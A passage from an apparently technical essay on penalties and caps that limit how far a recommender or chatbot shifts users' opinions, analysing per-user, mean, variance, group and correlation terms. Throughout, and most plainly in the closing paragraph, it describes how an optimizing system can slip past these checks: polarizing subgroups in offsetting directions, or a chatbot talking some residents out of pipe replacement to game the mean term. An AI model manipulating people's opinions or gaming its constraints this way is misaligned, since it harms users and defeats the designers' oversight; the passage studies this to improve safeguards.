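This result depends on the system's gains lining up with the existing camps. Suppose instead that each camp is split evenly between people with $e_i=+2$ and people with $e_i=-2$, perhaps because half live in cities and half in the country. Without the variance term, the system moves one half up by 1 point and the other half down by 1 point, apart from the common shift. This raises the variance only from 100 to 101, and the system can cancel the increase by moving each camp about 0.05 points toward the middle. The variance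 penalty then falls to zero, while city and country residents still move apart by almost 2 points.

W1 would register this movement in a population with only two positions, but barely in a more realistic one. If opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a random half of the people move up 1 point while the others move down 1 point, almost everyone who leaves a position is replaced by someone moving into it. W1 is then about 0.01 points at most, while the average absolute change is about 1 point.

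### Which changes still get through?

Whether a combined penalty applies to a change in opinion depends on how far each person moves and whether people move in the same direction. The table assumes that the per-user term is squared or has a threshold, and that the population term penalizes change in the mean.

| | Same direction | Opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| **Large changes** | Both terms | Per-user term |
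| **Small changes** | Population term | Possibly neither |

In the upper-right and lower-left cells, one type of penalty detects changes that the other misses. The lower-right cell contains several kinds of small, opposed changes. If they drive two camps apart, a shape term can detect them. If they are scattered at random over the population, neither the individuals nor the vote has changed much, and it is hard to say what the harm would be. The troublesome changes follow a division that the penalty ignores, as when people in the city move one way and people in the country the other. These can also add up under a weekly stepwise baseline, where twenty weeks of them would leave two groups that used to agree 40 points apart.

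### Penalizing the shift in each group

If the designer knows which groups might move apart, the population term can apply to each group's mean instead of the overall mean. The solution then has the same form within each group. Writing $e_G$ for the average of $e_i$ in group $G$,

$$d_i=\frac{e_i-e_G}{2L}+\frac{g+e_G}{2(L+M)}$$

In the two-camp example, where the system gained 4 per point from the upper half and nothing from the lower half, the upper half now moves up by 0.2 points instead of 1.1. The lower half doesn't move, because pushing it down no longer offsets the upper half's rise. The group term removes both the polarization and the offsetting between camps, without a separate variance term.

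This requires more data. With measurement errors of 10 points, the designer needs about 900 people in each group to detect a 1-point shift, and 22,500 to detect a 0.2-point shift. Ten yes-or-no characteristics, such as whether someone lives in a city or has a degree, define 1,024 groups. Putting 900 people in each would take about 920,000 people if the groups were equally large, which in practice they are not. Even if no opinion had changed, about three of the 1,024 groups would show a shift of more than three standard errors by chance.

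Sorting people by their measured baseline opinion also makes the group means shift without any influence from the system. Extreme answers tend to be more moderate the next time, so the low group's mean rises and the high group's mean falls. The designer can correct for this by sorting a control group in the same way, but this requires an even larger survey.

A simpler alternative is to check each characteristic separately, but opposite changes can cancel out within those broader groups. Suppose a population consists of equal numbers of young men, young women, older men and older women. The system shifts the opinions of young men and older women up by 1 point, and those of young women and older men down by 1 point. The averages for men, women, the young and the old all stay the same, although opinion in each of the four smaller groups has changed.

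In 2018 Michael Kearns and colleagues named a similar problem in automated decisions *fairness gerrymandering*. A lender's software can approve men and women at equal rates, and two racial groups at equal rates, while it rejects most men of one race and most women of the other. In both lending and opinion change, a rule that is met for a few broad groups can still be broken for their combinations. If the penalty is low for opinion changes that cancel out within the listed groups, training will favor those changes, even if the system isn't deliberately looking for such combinations.

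### Opinions that go together

Designers will probably write a penalty for each question, one for gun control and another for immigration. In the earlier example, where people sorted themselves into two camps on both questions, 500 people changed their immigration views by 20 points, so the per-user term of a combined penalty would detect the change. A smaller version of this sorting can go undetected by both terms.

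Suppose opinions on each question have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and knowing someone's view on gun control doesn't help predict their view on immigration. A system then raises immigration scores by 1 point for everyone above 50 on gun control and lowers them by 1 point for everyone else. No one has moved far, the mean is still 50, and the standard deviation on immigration has risen from 10 to 10.05. But the correlation between the two opinions has risen from zero to about 0.08. If the system uses a full 5-point allowance, the correlation reaches 0.36, but the standard deviation also rises above 11, which a variance term would detect.

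To discourage this directly, the designer can penalize changes in the correlation. This requires only a survey that asks each person both questions, not a panel. If answers were exact and the designer knew that the baseline correlation was zero, about 1,400 people would be enough to detect a rise to 0.08. But there can be many pairs of questions to check, since 20 questions make 190 pairs. The designer can also apply a distance such as W1 to all the questions at once, by comparing how many people hold each combination of views, but the sample needed grows steeply with the number of questions. Neither remedy penalizes swaps in which people exchange their whole set of opinions.

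### Caps instead of weights

So far each term has been a penalty weighed against the reward, so the system could move people any distance if the reward was high enough. A designer could set limits instead, for example that no user may move more than 5 points and the mean may not move more than 0.1.

Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study similar limits for a different quantity, welfare. They ask how an AI system whose choices affect many people can maximize total welfare while guaranteeing each person a minimum. They prove that the solution is the same as maximizing a weighted sum of people's welfare. Only people who would fall below their minimum without the guarantee get extra weight, and they get just enough to keep them at the minimum. The same construction works for groups.

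A cap on opinion change would act like a penalty weight that adjusts itself. This helps because all the calculations above depend on $g$, which the designer rarely knows. In the worked example, a weight of $M=9$ held the common shift to 0.1 points when $g$ was 2. If $g$ is 20, the same weight allows a shift of 1 point, and the designer would have needed $M=99$. A cap of 0.1 points limits the shift to 0.1 points in both cases. A cap on each user's change would also protect the hundred people whom a sum over a million users left almost unprotected, because no gain elsewhere would allow the system to move them past the cap.

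Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their method on 2,387 people's preferences about chatbot responses. Maximizing total welfare alone left some of these people worse off than choosing responses at random would have. Guaranteeing minimum levels of welfare prevented this but lowered average welfare, and higher minimums lowered it more. Most of the reduction came from protecting a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's.

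The comparison with opinions is only an analogy, because the proof relies on each person's welfare being a linear function of a short summary of the system's behavior, and opinions in a real network may not respond to a recommender so simply. The equivalence holds in the squared-cost example above because the system chooses each user's change directly.

Caps also bring back some of the earlier problems. As with a threshold, a system that gains from moving people will use the whole allowance. With a cap of 5 points per user and 0.1 points for the mean, it can move half the population up by 5 points and the other half down by 5. Caps therefore penalize small shifts in opposite directions even less than squared penalties do, unless the designer also sets caps for groups or for the shape of the distribution.

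Noise makes individual caps hard to enforce. With errors of 10 points, about 62 percent of users whose opinions haven't changed will appear to have moved by more than 5 points. A cap on the mean of a large group is far more practical.

A system may also be unable to meet a cap without interfering with people's opinions. The theorem of Wojtowicz and colleagues requires that at least one option satisfies all the limits. Doing nothing always satisfies them if the baseline is what people would have thought without the system. But if the baseline is what people thought at the start, a scandal that moves everyone by 10 points breaks a 5-point cap, and the system can comply only by persuading people to move back toward their original opinions.

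Finally, a cap forbids a large change no matter how valuable it is, just as an absolute rule against irreversible change would forbid making an omelette. Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a compromise for welfare, in which the limit on a person's loss rises with the gain to society as a whole. A designer could similarly let the limit on opinion change rise with the benefit of the change, but would then have to quantify the benefit of persuading someone of something.

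### More weights and more penalized learning

Closing each gap with a combined penalty gives the designer more weights to set. For 20 political questions, a per-user term, a mean term and a variance term for each question require 60 weights, and a term for each pair of questions adds 190. A 1-point shift matters more on a question that is about to come to a vote, so the designer has a reason not to use the same weight for every question. The weights also can't be tuned one at a time. In the worked example, raising the weight on the mean made opinions in the lower half of the population start to shift, when they had not been moving before.

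Combined penalties may be heavier for answers that inform people. When a chatbot truthfully told the residents of a town about lead in their water, everyone moved 25 points toward replacing the pipes. With squared penalties and $L=1$, the per-user penalty alone is 625 for each resident. Adding a mean term with $M=9$ raises this to 6,250. If half the residents had moved 25 points one way and half the other way, the combined penalty would still be 625 for each resident. The mean term penalizes shared changes most, and a fact that is equally relevant to everyone tends to produce such changes.

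Under the same formula, a chatbot rewarded for each point it moves residents toward replacement would do best by talking some of them out of replacement, starting with those whose movement earns it the least. This would keep the mean closer to its baseline and let the chatbot tell the other residents more about the lead.
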